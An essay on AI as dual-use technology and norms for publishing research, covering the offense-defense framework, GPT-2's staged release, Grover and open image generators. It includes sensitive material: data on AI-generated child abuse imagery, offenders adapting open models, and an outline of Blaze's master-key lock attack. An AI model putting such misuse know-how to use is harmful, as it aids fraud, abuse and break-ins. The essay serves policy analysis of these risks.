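# Whether growing AI capability widens the range of harmful uses, and what that means for publishing AI research

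## The claim and the theory of publication behind it

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can be used for both good and harm. A program that writes fluent letters can also write fraudulent ones, and a program that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the software's owner. AI researchers have mostly published their work openly, often with the code. Since the late 2010s, they have debated with one another and with outsiders whether some of it should stay private.

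In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe predicted that if AI continues to become more powerful, more harmful uses will continue to emerge, and they therefore advised researchers to think hard about what they publish. They were then at the University of Oxford, writing just after the dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. At the time, people had in mind misuses of similar technology: machine-written disinformation, faked video and voices, automated phishing, and mass surveillance.

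Here, a harmful use is the deliberate use of an AI system, or of a result from AI research, to injure, defraud, coerce or attack. Capability means which tasks a system can complete and how reliably it completes them. Publication means any release to people outside the developer, including printing a paper and giving paying customers access to a running model.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask a narrower question than their advice might suggest. They consider only the security value of disclosure, meaning whether publishing a given piece of research does more to help people misuse it or to help others guard against the misuse. The answer, for any piece of knowledge, is its offense-defense balance. They leave out publication's other effects, such as speeding up science, letting outsiders catch mistakes and putting useful tools in more hands. If publication favours defenders, the case for it is nearly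 settled, since most of the other reasons also support publishing. If it favours attackers, a researcher still has to weigh those other reasons and may rightly publish anyway.

Security scholars had already studied when disclosure helps or harms security. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships", and looked for the conditions that favour each. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), Shapiro and Siegel considered whether governments should share information that terrorists might use, and complained that the reflex never to share it had led officials to keep far too much private. Shevlane and Dafoe added a list of factors general enough to compare whole fields, and suspected that AI researchers had been borrowing their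 conclusions from the wrong field.

### Three ways for harmful use to widen

The word "avenues" covers three different changes: a harm that people already commit can take less money or effort, more people can become able to commit it, or a harm can become possible that nobody could commit before.

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message to deceive that person, shows the difference between lowering the cost of a crime and making it possible for more people. A gang with good writers can already do it, but a text generator lets the gang send far more messages for the same money. The same program lets a fraudster who does not write the victim's language commit the crime too. Both are uses of AI for an existing crime, whereas steering a swarm of thousands of small drones would be a new capability, because no team of human pilots could do it.

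The drone example comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a report with twenty-six authors, including Dafoe, that had already sorted future threats in a similar way. They forecast that existing threats would expand as AI cut the cost of attacks, which would increase the number of attackers, the pace of attacks and the range of targets. They also expected new threats, some aimed at weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems, and expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Their category of expansion includes both lower costs and a larger number of attackers, which are worth separating because publication affects them differently. A tool that saves a competent gang an afternoon may give a teenager something they could never have built. Brundage and colleagues made their near-term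 forecast on the condition that nobody developed adequate defences in the meantime.

AI could widen the range of harmful uses by enabling more people to do harm or by making new kinds of harm possible, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Participants interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study of online trust and safety, described a lower barrier to entry and a wider range of bad actors, which is the first kind of widening. One of their worries was teenagers' use of "nudification" apps, which fake nude pictures of real people. On cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has so far mainly increased the speed and scale of existing methods, with little that is new in kind.

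The prediction is close to a truism if it is only about what could happen. Frauds and break-ins consist of tasks, and a system that can complete more tasks will eventually complete some that a criminal needs. Evidence can count against the prediction only if "avenues" means harms that people actually commit. For a more capable system to lead to those harms, someone must also want to commit them, the system must work better than the methods already available, and defenders, who may well have the same system, must fail to keep up.

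### What there is to publish

Shevlane and Dafoe treat publication as a range of options, so a researcher with a worrying result can do more than publish it in full or withhold it. At one end, the researcher shares only a bare insight, perhaps just that something can be done, from which a rival learns that the search can succeed. A paper explains the method. With code, readers don't have to implement the method themselves, and with data, they don't have to collect training examples. With model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, they can skip the training itself, which is the expensive part for a large model. At the other end is a tool with an easy interface, which people can use without any technical understanding.

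People can now measure how much work each item saves. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can reproduce the results of machine learning papers. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The figure was 27% for papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model first, and 12% for papers without code. These drops are large, though some of the difference may come from the papers themselves, since each figure covers a different group of papers. Human readers do better from the text alone but don't always succeed. *RECLAIM* cites a 2019 replication effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code.

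Hosted access is hard to place on this scale because customers can use the model without getting a copy of it. Shevlane (2022) later argued that debate about publication norms had focused on how widely to share information, that controlling information has limits, and that developers can also treat AI software as a tool that people use remotely under the developer's control. Such access lets the developer screen users and cut them off. Neither is possible with open weights, which anyone can download and nobody can recall.

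Researchers can also choose when to publish, since work withheld today can still be released later. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) generally favours radical transparency, but it would let researchers withhold material if they list what is missing, justify the omission, set out mitigations and a way for others to get access, and name the condition under which they will revisit the decision.

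### What attackers gain

In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, how much attackers gain from publication depends on two factors. One is counterfactual possession, the possibility that attackers will get the knowledge even if the researcher never publishes it. They may work it out themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait a short time for another laboratory to publish something similar. Where any of these is likely, withholding the research only delays the attackers.

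The same test has since become the standard way to think about deployed models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gets from a model beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide. By this definition, a chatbot that recites a library book provides no uplift, even if the book's contents are alarming.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the idea into a formula. It covers more routes than the three of 2020, among them theft, purchase through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training a copy on the answers of somebody else's hosted model. Suppose an actor finds a substitute for an unpublished capability at a steady rate of λ per year. The chance that the actor still has none after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If the capability is worth *q* to that actor, publishing it adds,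 on average,

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what the actor has at that date. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. One year on, publication would be worth 39% of *q* to those attackers and 50% of *q* to those defenders. The rates are assumptions and the steadiness is a convenience. But the formula makes plain that the gain is a product, and that either factor can bring it to nothing. An actor who would have the capability anyway gains nothing from publication, and neither does an actor who cannot use it.

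The other factor on the attackers' side is what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption capacity, an actor's ability to understand published work and put it to use. Most criminals do not read conference papers, and those who do may lack the computers, the data or the unwritten know-how that a working scientist picks up from colleagues. The range of publishable items matters so much because each step along it lowers the capacity a user needs.

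In 2020 an attacker's absorption capacity depended mostly on whom they could recruit, but that has begun to change. An agent that can rebuild even 12% of papers from text and data in effect gives an attacker some of the help they would otherwise have to recruit. The papers in *RECLAIM* are ordinary machine learning papers, not instructions for causing harm, so extending this result to harmful uses is an inference. If it holds, growing capability makes old publications more usable, including those their authors no longer control, and the range of harmful uses can widen even if nobody publishes anything new.

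### What defenders gain

Both factors also apply to defenders. A bank that already knows about a method of fraud learns nothing from a paper on it, and a small charity with no security staff may learn of the method but be unable to act on it. Publication does the most good when attackers already have the knowledge and defenders lack it, because attackers then gain little from it.

Defenders also need a remedy, so Shevlane and Dafoe add three considerations that have no counterpart among attackers: how many more people will work on a fix once the problem is public, whether an adequate fix exists, and what it would cost to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Making a problem public can draw in students, competitors and volunteers beyond the few who already knew about it. The extra people help little if the problem has no solution. Even a perfect solution protects nobody until it is in place,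 and some have to be installed in every house in the country.

The defender has to complete more steps than the attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for software. An attacker has to discover a flaw, build an exploit and strike, while the defender has to discover the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. If both learn of the flaw at the same time and nothing else favours the defender, the attacker finishes first, so equal access to knowledge does not benefit both sides equally.

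The factors are listed without weights, so two people can agree on every factor and still disagree about the overall effect of publication, particularly when it helps a few capable attackers a little and many weak defenders somewhat more.

### The Goldilocks zone

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe consider which attackers gain most from publication. They suggest a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use the published work but not so skilled that they would have had it anyway.

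Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording. It publishes a paper first, then the code some months later, and finally the weights. Three attackers are watching: a lone fraudster with a laptop, a criminal group that employs two good programmers, and a state intelligence agency with its own AI laboratory.

The fraudster can't understand the paper, but the group's programmers can follow it and might have a rough version working after a few months of trial and error. The paper doesn't change the agency's work, since its own version is nearly finished. The later release of the code saves the group most of those months but barely helps the fraudster, who has no data and doesn't know how to train a model. Once the weights are released too, the fraudster can download the model, follow a tutorial and do the job in an evening.

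The table below applies Commey's product to the story, using invented figures only to show the pattern. In each cell, the first number is the usefulness of everything released so far, from 0 to 1, and the second is the chance that the attacker would still lack such a model a year later if the laboratory had kept quiet.

| Attacker | Paper | Paper and code | Paper, code and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
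| Lone fraudster | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Criminal group | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Intelligence agency | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

When only the paper has been published, only the group is in the zone. Releasing the weights extends the zone to the lone fraudster, and an easy app would extend it further. Lone fraudsters far outnumber criminal groups that employ programmers, so they may do more harm in total even if each gains less. But one competent group may steal more than a hundred incompetent fraudsters. We can't tell from the table which harm is larger, because it measures only capability.

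Recent work on biology gives some support to the idea of this zone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of how AI models help people with biological tasks, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It suggests that experts in the field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. But novices may already be in the zone for work done entirely on a computer. The review cites a study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The evidence for hands-on laboratory work is mixed.

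The zone is a better guide to harms that become easier to cause or more common than to harms without precedent, because it is based on the assumption that the most capable attackers already have the knowledge. If a discovery is new, the intelligence agency does not have it either, and with its staff and computers may be the first to use it.

### Software, pathogens, locks and bombs

The factors prove useful when Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields. They find that disclosing software flaws often favours defence. Other people may well discover the same flaw, so secrecy offers little protection. A patch is usually possible, and it can be distributed online to millions of machines at almost no cost. For these reasons, the custom in computer security is for the finder to tell the maker privately, allow a fixed period for repairs, by industry norm 90 days, and then publish.

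Landolt and colleagues name three conditions for that custom to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before anyone rediscovers it, and users must have time to update before attackers can work out an attack from the patch. In their view, AI now makes all three harder to meet, because agents can find the same flaw independently with little effort, and the time from a patch to a working attack has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. These changes have opposite effects on Shevlane and Dafoe's balance. Secrecy protects less when others can easily rediscover a flaw, which is a reason to tell defenders soon, but telling the whole world does more harm when attackers can quickly exploit the patch. The 2020 conclusion therefore needs checking again, even for software.

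The case for publication looks weaker for research on dangerous pathogens. A paper on what makes a virus spread may give vaccine developers a start, but a vaccine takes a long time to make and test, may never arrive, and then has to be given to each person across whole populations. The main protection against misuse is attackers' limited absorption capacity, or ability to use the research, since few have the skills to grow and handle a pathogen. Publication does not create that protection.

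Locks are the most instructive case because secrecy also went wrong there. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that anyone with the key to one lock in a typical master-keyed building could make the master key to all of them. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) describes the attack for the public. It takes a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and usually fewer than fifty tries at the lock. The attack leaves no evidence and requires so little skill that absorption capacity is no barrier. For most owners, the only complete remedy available was to give up master keys, and because locks can't be updated remotely, someone had to change them in person. Blaze first shared the details privately with locksmiths, police and security specialists, then published them once there were signs that they were circulating underground.

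Blaze (2003) recalls in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that locksmiths were furious, and that most of their letters complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought the two complaints cancelled each other out, but each was true of some attackers. Burglars and students who already knew the trick from others gained nothing from the paper, while a dishonest tenant who had never heard of it gained a lot. Blaze's argument about the defenders is better. Blaze was told that the trade had known for more than half a century, yet it had not warned its customers, who kept buying vulnerable systems while better designs failed for lack of buyers. When a remedy is slow and expensive to spread, that is a reason to publish with care, but it is also a reason the trade should have started spreading it fifty years earlier.

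Nuclear engineering is the extreme case in this comparison. Knowing how a bomb works does very little to help a city survive one, and more researchers are unlikely to find a fix. States rely instead on measures such as deterrence and guarding nuclear materials. Defenders gain so little from disclosure that even a modest benefit to attackers makes it a net harm.

### Habits are harder to patch than code

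Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed concepts and conclusions from computer security as though AI belonged in the same category as software. They doubt the comparison mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits. A faked phone call works because people trust a familiar voice, machine-written propaganda because readers take fluent prose as a sign of a human writer, and faked video because viewers treat film as proof. Millions of people share these habits, and no company can change them overnight with an update. The relevant factors on the list are therefore those concerning the remedy, since an adequate one may not exist or may be very hard to spread.

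The argument is good, but it does not cover every case. Some AI misuse targets ordinary software, where individual flaws can be patched as easily as before. Some habits also change faster than one might fear, at least inside institutions. A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity sooner than the public can learn to distrust them. Warning people also requires publishing something. People who have heard that voices can be cloned may hang up and call back, but to learn this they need only the news, or at most a demonstration, and not the model's weights. The weakness of social defences is therefore a much stronger reason against releasing finished tools than against telling people that such tools exist.

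Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that people should not assume publishing AI research favours defence just because disclosing software flaws often does. They suspect the security benefits may be weaker for AI, but they do not say that publication generally does more harm than good. They recommend that AI researchers look to several neighbouring fields, judge whole strands of research instead of single papers, and develop a policy suited to the particular problems of their own field. They had little to go on besides analogy, because in January 2020 there was hardly any experience of deliberate misuse of modern AI, compared with decades of experience with software, pathogens, locks and bombs.

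## Text generation: the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages, on 14 February 2019. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The law professor Rebecca Crootof describes one of GPT-2's best-known results in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, the model wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news story.

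In its announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half the model's samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But users could adapt it to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

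OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of these things by hand, so the main worry was that the model would make them cheaper. OpenAI also acknowledged that there might be misuses nobody could yet foresee.

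OpenAI therefore published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It knew other laboratories could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped to limit who would do so first and to give researchers time to discuss what such models might do. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

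Many researchers were sure that the staged release was wrong. A day after the announcement, Howard described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some seeing nothing special in the model and suspecting a bid for publicity (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of risks, with no rigorous assessment that outsiders could check. Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. Crootof, by contrast, thought that the irreversibility of a release favoured caution, but warned that a strict version of this argument could hold back useful technology.

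### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a plan for staged release. It would release versions with more and more parameters, or individual weights, and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released to the public | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
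| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release strategy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

OpenAI first reported the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019), a technology news site, covered the final release the same day.

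*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, presents the waiting periods as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI had listed what it considered before each release, including how easily people could get coherent text from a model, how soon others might replicate it, and whether anyone seemed to be misusing it. It did not say how serious any of these concerns would have to be for it to stop. It came closest to a stopping rule in August, when it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one.

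### What the waiting periods revealed

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

That is reasonable but incomplete, because staging a release makes this kind of result likely. Each version counts as a small addition to the previous one, which is already public, so a developer can release a long series of small increases without asking whether it would have accepted the total increase at once. Here the larger rise in credibility came with the August release. The scores also don't measure the cost of producing text, which was the original worry. A propagandist might accept text that is no more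 convincing than before if it takes a tenth of the labour.

A second group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could adapt the model. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and these versions generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or would gain much from it.

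OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI did not think was accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-generated, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. It would flag 95 machine-generated articles and 495 human ones, so people would have written about five of every six flagged articles. OpenAI recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and evidence about where a text came from. It published the detector knowing that this would also help people evade it.

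OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely once text generators were more reliable and coherent.

OpenAI reported this finding on the day it released the full model, so its evidence from the previous nine months was mostly about the smaller versions. That evidence is of little use for predicting what people would do with the largest model once anyone could download it.

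### Grover, a fake-news generator built for defence

While OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a model to generate fake news, the use OpenAI feared. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented the model, Grover, which writes a complete news article to match a headline and, optionally, a website, date and author that the user supplies. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2's.

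The team asked paid workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds. They rated articles from real propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the originals. The comparison therefore shows that Grover could improve on bad human writing. The workers were largely judging style, since they were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source.

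The argument for publishing rested on a different result. After training on 5,000 of Grover's articles, a version of Grover could tell machine-written news from human news with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 73% for the best other detectors. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, and that keeping generators private would leave defenders with few options.

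Some of that lead came from size, because the 92% was the largest Grover's score and the rival detectors were at most about a quarter as big. At a similar size, Grover was still better at spotting the largest model's articles, with about 80% accuracy against 70% for a version of GPT-2 and 68% for Google's BERT, so roughly half the advantage remains. The effect of size also gives defenders a reason to want large models, because Grover's accuracy rose above 98% when the detector was larger than the generator and fell below 81% when it was smaller.

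Detection also depended on how the attacker set the generator. Grover sampled each word from only the most likely candidates, which together made up a chosen share of the total probability. Its text was easier to detect if that share was too large, because odd words appeared, or too small, because the text lacked the unusual words that people sometimes use. With a cut-off of 96%, the chance that a person writes 100 words without using one outside the permitted set is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Detection was hardest between about 94% and 98%, where neither problem was obvious. The team also considered having the generator write many articles and keeping only the most convincing, but found that this worked poorly for long texts.

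Detection would be harder on a real platform than in the test. When the detector had only a few articles from a particular attacker to learn from, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised accuracy to around 78%, which is evidence that publishing even a weaker generator can help defenders. A deeper problem is that the detector identifies machine-written text whether or not it is false. As more honest people write with AI, knowing that a machine wrote an article becomes weaker evidence that the article is fake.

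The Grover team also staged its release, publishing the code and the smaller models but at first giving the largest only to researchers who applied. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Rowan Zellers reported that more than 30 teams had received it, and acknowledged that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired the arrangement. Zellers thought the risk was small because the text was still flawed, propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message, and anyone serious could train a better model. The largest Grover had cost about $35,000, including the data. The team made that model public some months later.

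### Replications and a change of argument

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had now replicated it. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* reports a comment from Gokaslan that OpenAI's delay looked excessive, because people who disclose software flaws often wait only about a month.

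The demonstration was effective, but describing it as the work of two students understates its difficulty. They worked with experienced colleagues, Google supplied the computing, and they adapted code that the Grover team had already published, which made it easier to replicate the model OpenAI had withheld. A state or a well-funded propaganda firm could have done the same, but a lone spammer probably needed the finished weights, which the students then released.

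Replication did not always succeed. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a model of the same size and announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that it would go public on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to release it. Leahy decided against the release after discussing it with others. Leahy's addendum reported that, by then, tests had also shown that the copy performed significantly worse than the original.

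Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued for open release twice, for different reasons. He first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, saying that such models were not dangerous. In September 2019, his own team released CTRL, a model that users steer with codes for style, content and task (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019). At 1.63 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than GPT-2. Socher now accepted that language models carried dangers, but argued that researchers need access to them, as they do to information security tools, to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Salesforce added that an open release would support reproducibility and a discussion based on facts.

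A person can change their mind about how dangerous a model is, but if harmlessness and danger are both reasons for release, no finding about danger could ever count against it. Socher's second argument needs evidence that access helps defenders more than attackers. Grover provided a little of this evidence for detecting machine-generated text, but a detector does not fix the weakness in readers the way a patch fixes a program.

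By November, anyone could already download a replica of GPT-2 and a larger model from Salesforce, so withholding the final version protected very little. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a full test case of staged release.

### False alarm or early practice

There is a strong case that the alarm was false if it was about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI looked for misuse and found none worth reporting, the model's text was unreliable, and no known wave of fake news followed the full-size replicas that appeared in August and September, before OpenAI's final release. OpenAI's caution might explain the lack of harm in the first six months, but it is unlikely to explain it after the replicas came out.

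The misuses OpenAI warned of in 2019 did occur later, with better models. OpenAI has since published reports on accounts it closed for using its models in propaganda campaigns and scams, which fits the lower barrier to entry that trust and safety workers described in 2026. But closed accounts are a poor measure of damage. They show that people tried to misuse the models, but not how many people the messages deceived or whether the same groups would have written them by hand. They also leave out the misuse of open models, which is much harder to count.

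A spammer's success with a much stronger model is little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. But it suggests that the apparent lack of misuse in 2019 was not proof that text generators would stay harmless. OpenAI had said in August that year that the problems with large models would grow, and in November that better text would make misuse more likely.

There is good evidence that the release served as practice, at least for the people who took part. Grover's screening and Leahy's change of mind are part of that evidence. Crootof also credits OpenAI's example with influencing Hugging Face, which limited its release of a chatbot and explained how people might misuse it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that some still recommended staging four years later. The GPT-2 release was also an early trial of asking outsiders to test a model before its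 full release.

Others also drew less useful lessons. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a text generator with 345 million parameters, reasoning that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size. That reasoning would permit the release of any model once a competitor had released one as large. OpenAI never had to apply its condition for stopping, because no partner's finding or reported attack forced it to choose between its release schedule and its concerns. As a result, nobody gained practice at withholding a model after evidence of harm had emerged.

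## Synthetic images and voices: openly released generators

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, the company first gave access to a limited group, but it released the model to the public within about two weeks. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code first. It also described an ethical dispute, since the model lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator, from depicting public figures. Someone leaked a copy before the public release, and according to the technology site ActuIA, users of the message board 4chan made nude images with it.

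Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's code and weights on 22 August. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the model would run on most recent consumer hardware. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

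The method behind Stable Diffusion was already public when Stability AI released the model's weights. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits earlier work that the model's lead researchers had presented at an academic conference that year. Releasing the weights therefore mattered most to people who could not have built a generator from the paper, whether their purposes were harmful or harmless.

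Most people wanted openly released generators for ordinary reasons. Artists and small firms could use them commercially, adapt them to their own style and run them without sending their work to a company. Researchers could examine and change the model itself, which a hosted service rarely allows. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that searches for images of child sexual abuse and works to remove them. In *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts call open models the tool of choice for offenders who make such images with AI, but accept that these models also support legitimate research and innovation.

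### A filter that the user controls

Stable Diffusion came with a filter to block unwanted images. A company that hosts a generator can run every image through such a filter before the customer sees it, but someone who runs the generator on a home computer can choose not to use the filter.

The developer can't repair a model after releasing it openly. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working. People install patches for software flaws to protect themselves from attackers, but the attacker is the one who would have to install a fix for an image generator.

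### From face swaps to a single photograph

Faked sexual pictures are older than AI. British law treats a "pseudo-photograph" of a child like a photograph, and since 2009 it has also covered drawings and animations. Face-swapping programs, which put one person's face on another's body, made such forgeries easier to produce and extended them to video. The first AI abuse videos that IWF analysts saw were face swaps that put a known victim's face on an adult performer.

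Nudification apps can make a fake nude image from an ordinary photograph of someone in clothes. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had made or shared the images. In South Korea the following year, groups on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of fakes from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people police eventually arrested there were teenagers. Few of them could have produced convincing forgeries by hand, so the apps clearly made this harm possible for many more people.

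AI-generated images of child abuse are harder to classify. For someone who would otherwise collect real photographs, a generator mainly provides a cheaper and endless supply. But two of its uses come close to being new. One is blackmail. Blackmailers used to need a real intimate picture that the child had sent or that someone had taken. Now they can use a fake to blackmail a child who refuses to send one. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by NCMEC, the American centre that receives technology companies' reports of child exploitation, describes cases where this happened.

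Offenders also make new images of people whose abuse ended years ago. A woman the IWF calls Olivia was photographed by her abuser between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders, who could already copy the old photographs, have adapted generators to produce any number of new pictures of her as a child. This depends on open weights, because adapting a model in this way requires a copy of it. On one forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such adapted models, some of which imitated identified victims. Some newer generators need no adaptation and only one picture of a child.

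### What the counts measure

The IWF has the longest detailed series, and its growth rates for 2025 range from 14% to 26,385%, depending on what it counts.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | |
| AI images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | 6,310 |

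The figures for reports come from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two approximate figures follow from the 14% rise in all AI material in 2025 given in the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF used the same definitions in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Images then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with a slightly revised 4,512 for all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

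The series includes only images realistic enough for British law to treat as photographs. Analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or the data attached to the file shows this, so the count misses more as the fakes improve. The count also depends on how much analysts search, because they look for material themselves as well as following up reports. The jump in videos is too large for either problem to explain, and it fits the analysts' observation that the first fully synthetic videos were jerky and unconvincing, while realistic ones are now common. The smaller changes are weaker evidence. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025.

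The American figures are far larger, and for a while they misled people. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse photographs, and had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" whenever the scan found a possible match. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-generated image. They made up at least 78% of all AI-related reports in those months, which newspapers and senators had taken as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

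Pfefferkorn concluded that the true volume was very low. It is low compared with 1.5 million, but not negligible. NCMEC attributes more than 7,000 of the 2025 reports to people making or possessing AI abuse images, and more than 30,000 to people trying to make them. Over three years, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated.

Hotlines count only the images that somebody finds or reports, so surveys of children may come closer to the number of victims. UNICEF, the anti-trafficking network ECPAT and Interpol asked children in 11 countries whether anyone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. They estimated that this had happened to at least 1.2 million children, and to one child in 25 in some countries. The total must be scaled up from a sample, and it depends on children knowing about the fakes and being willing to disclose them. British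 children are also reporting more suspected fakes. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though some of these may involve ordinary photo editing.

None of these series has a useful baseline from before August 2022. NCMEC began counting in January 2023, and the IWF began monitoring AI material at about the same time. The series show that the harm grew after capable generators became public, but not how much of it would have happened if Stability AI had kept its model weights private.

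### Voice Engine and the voices already for sale

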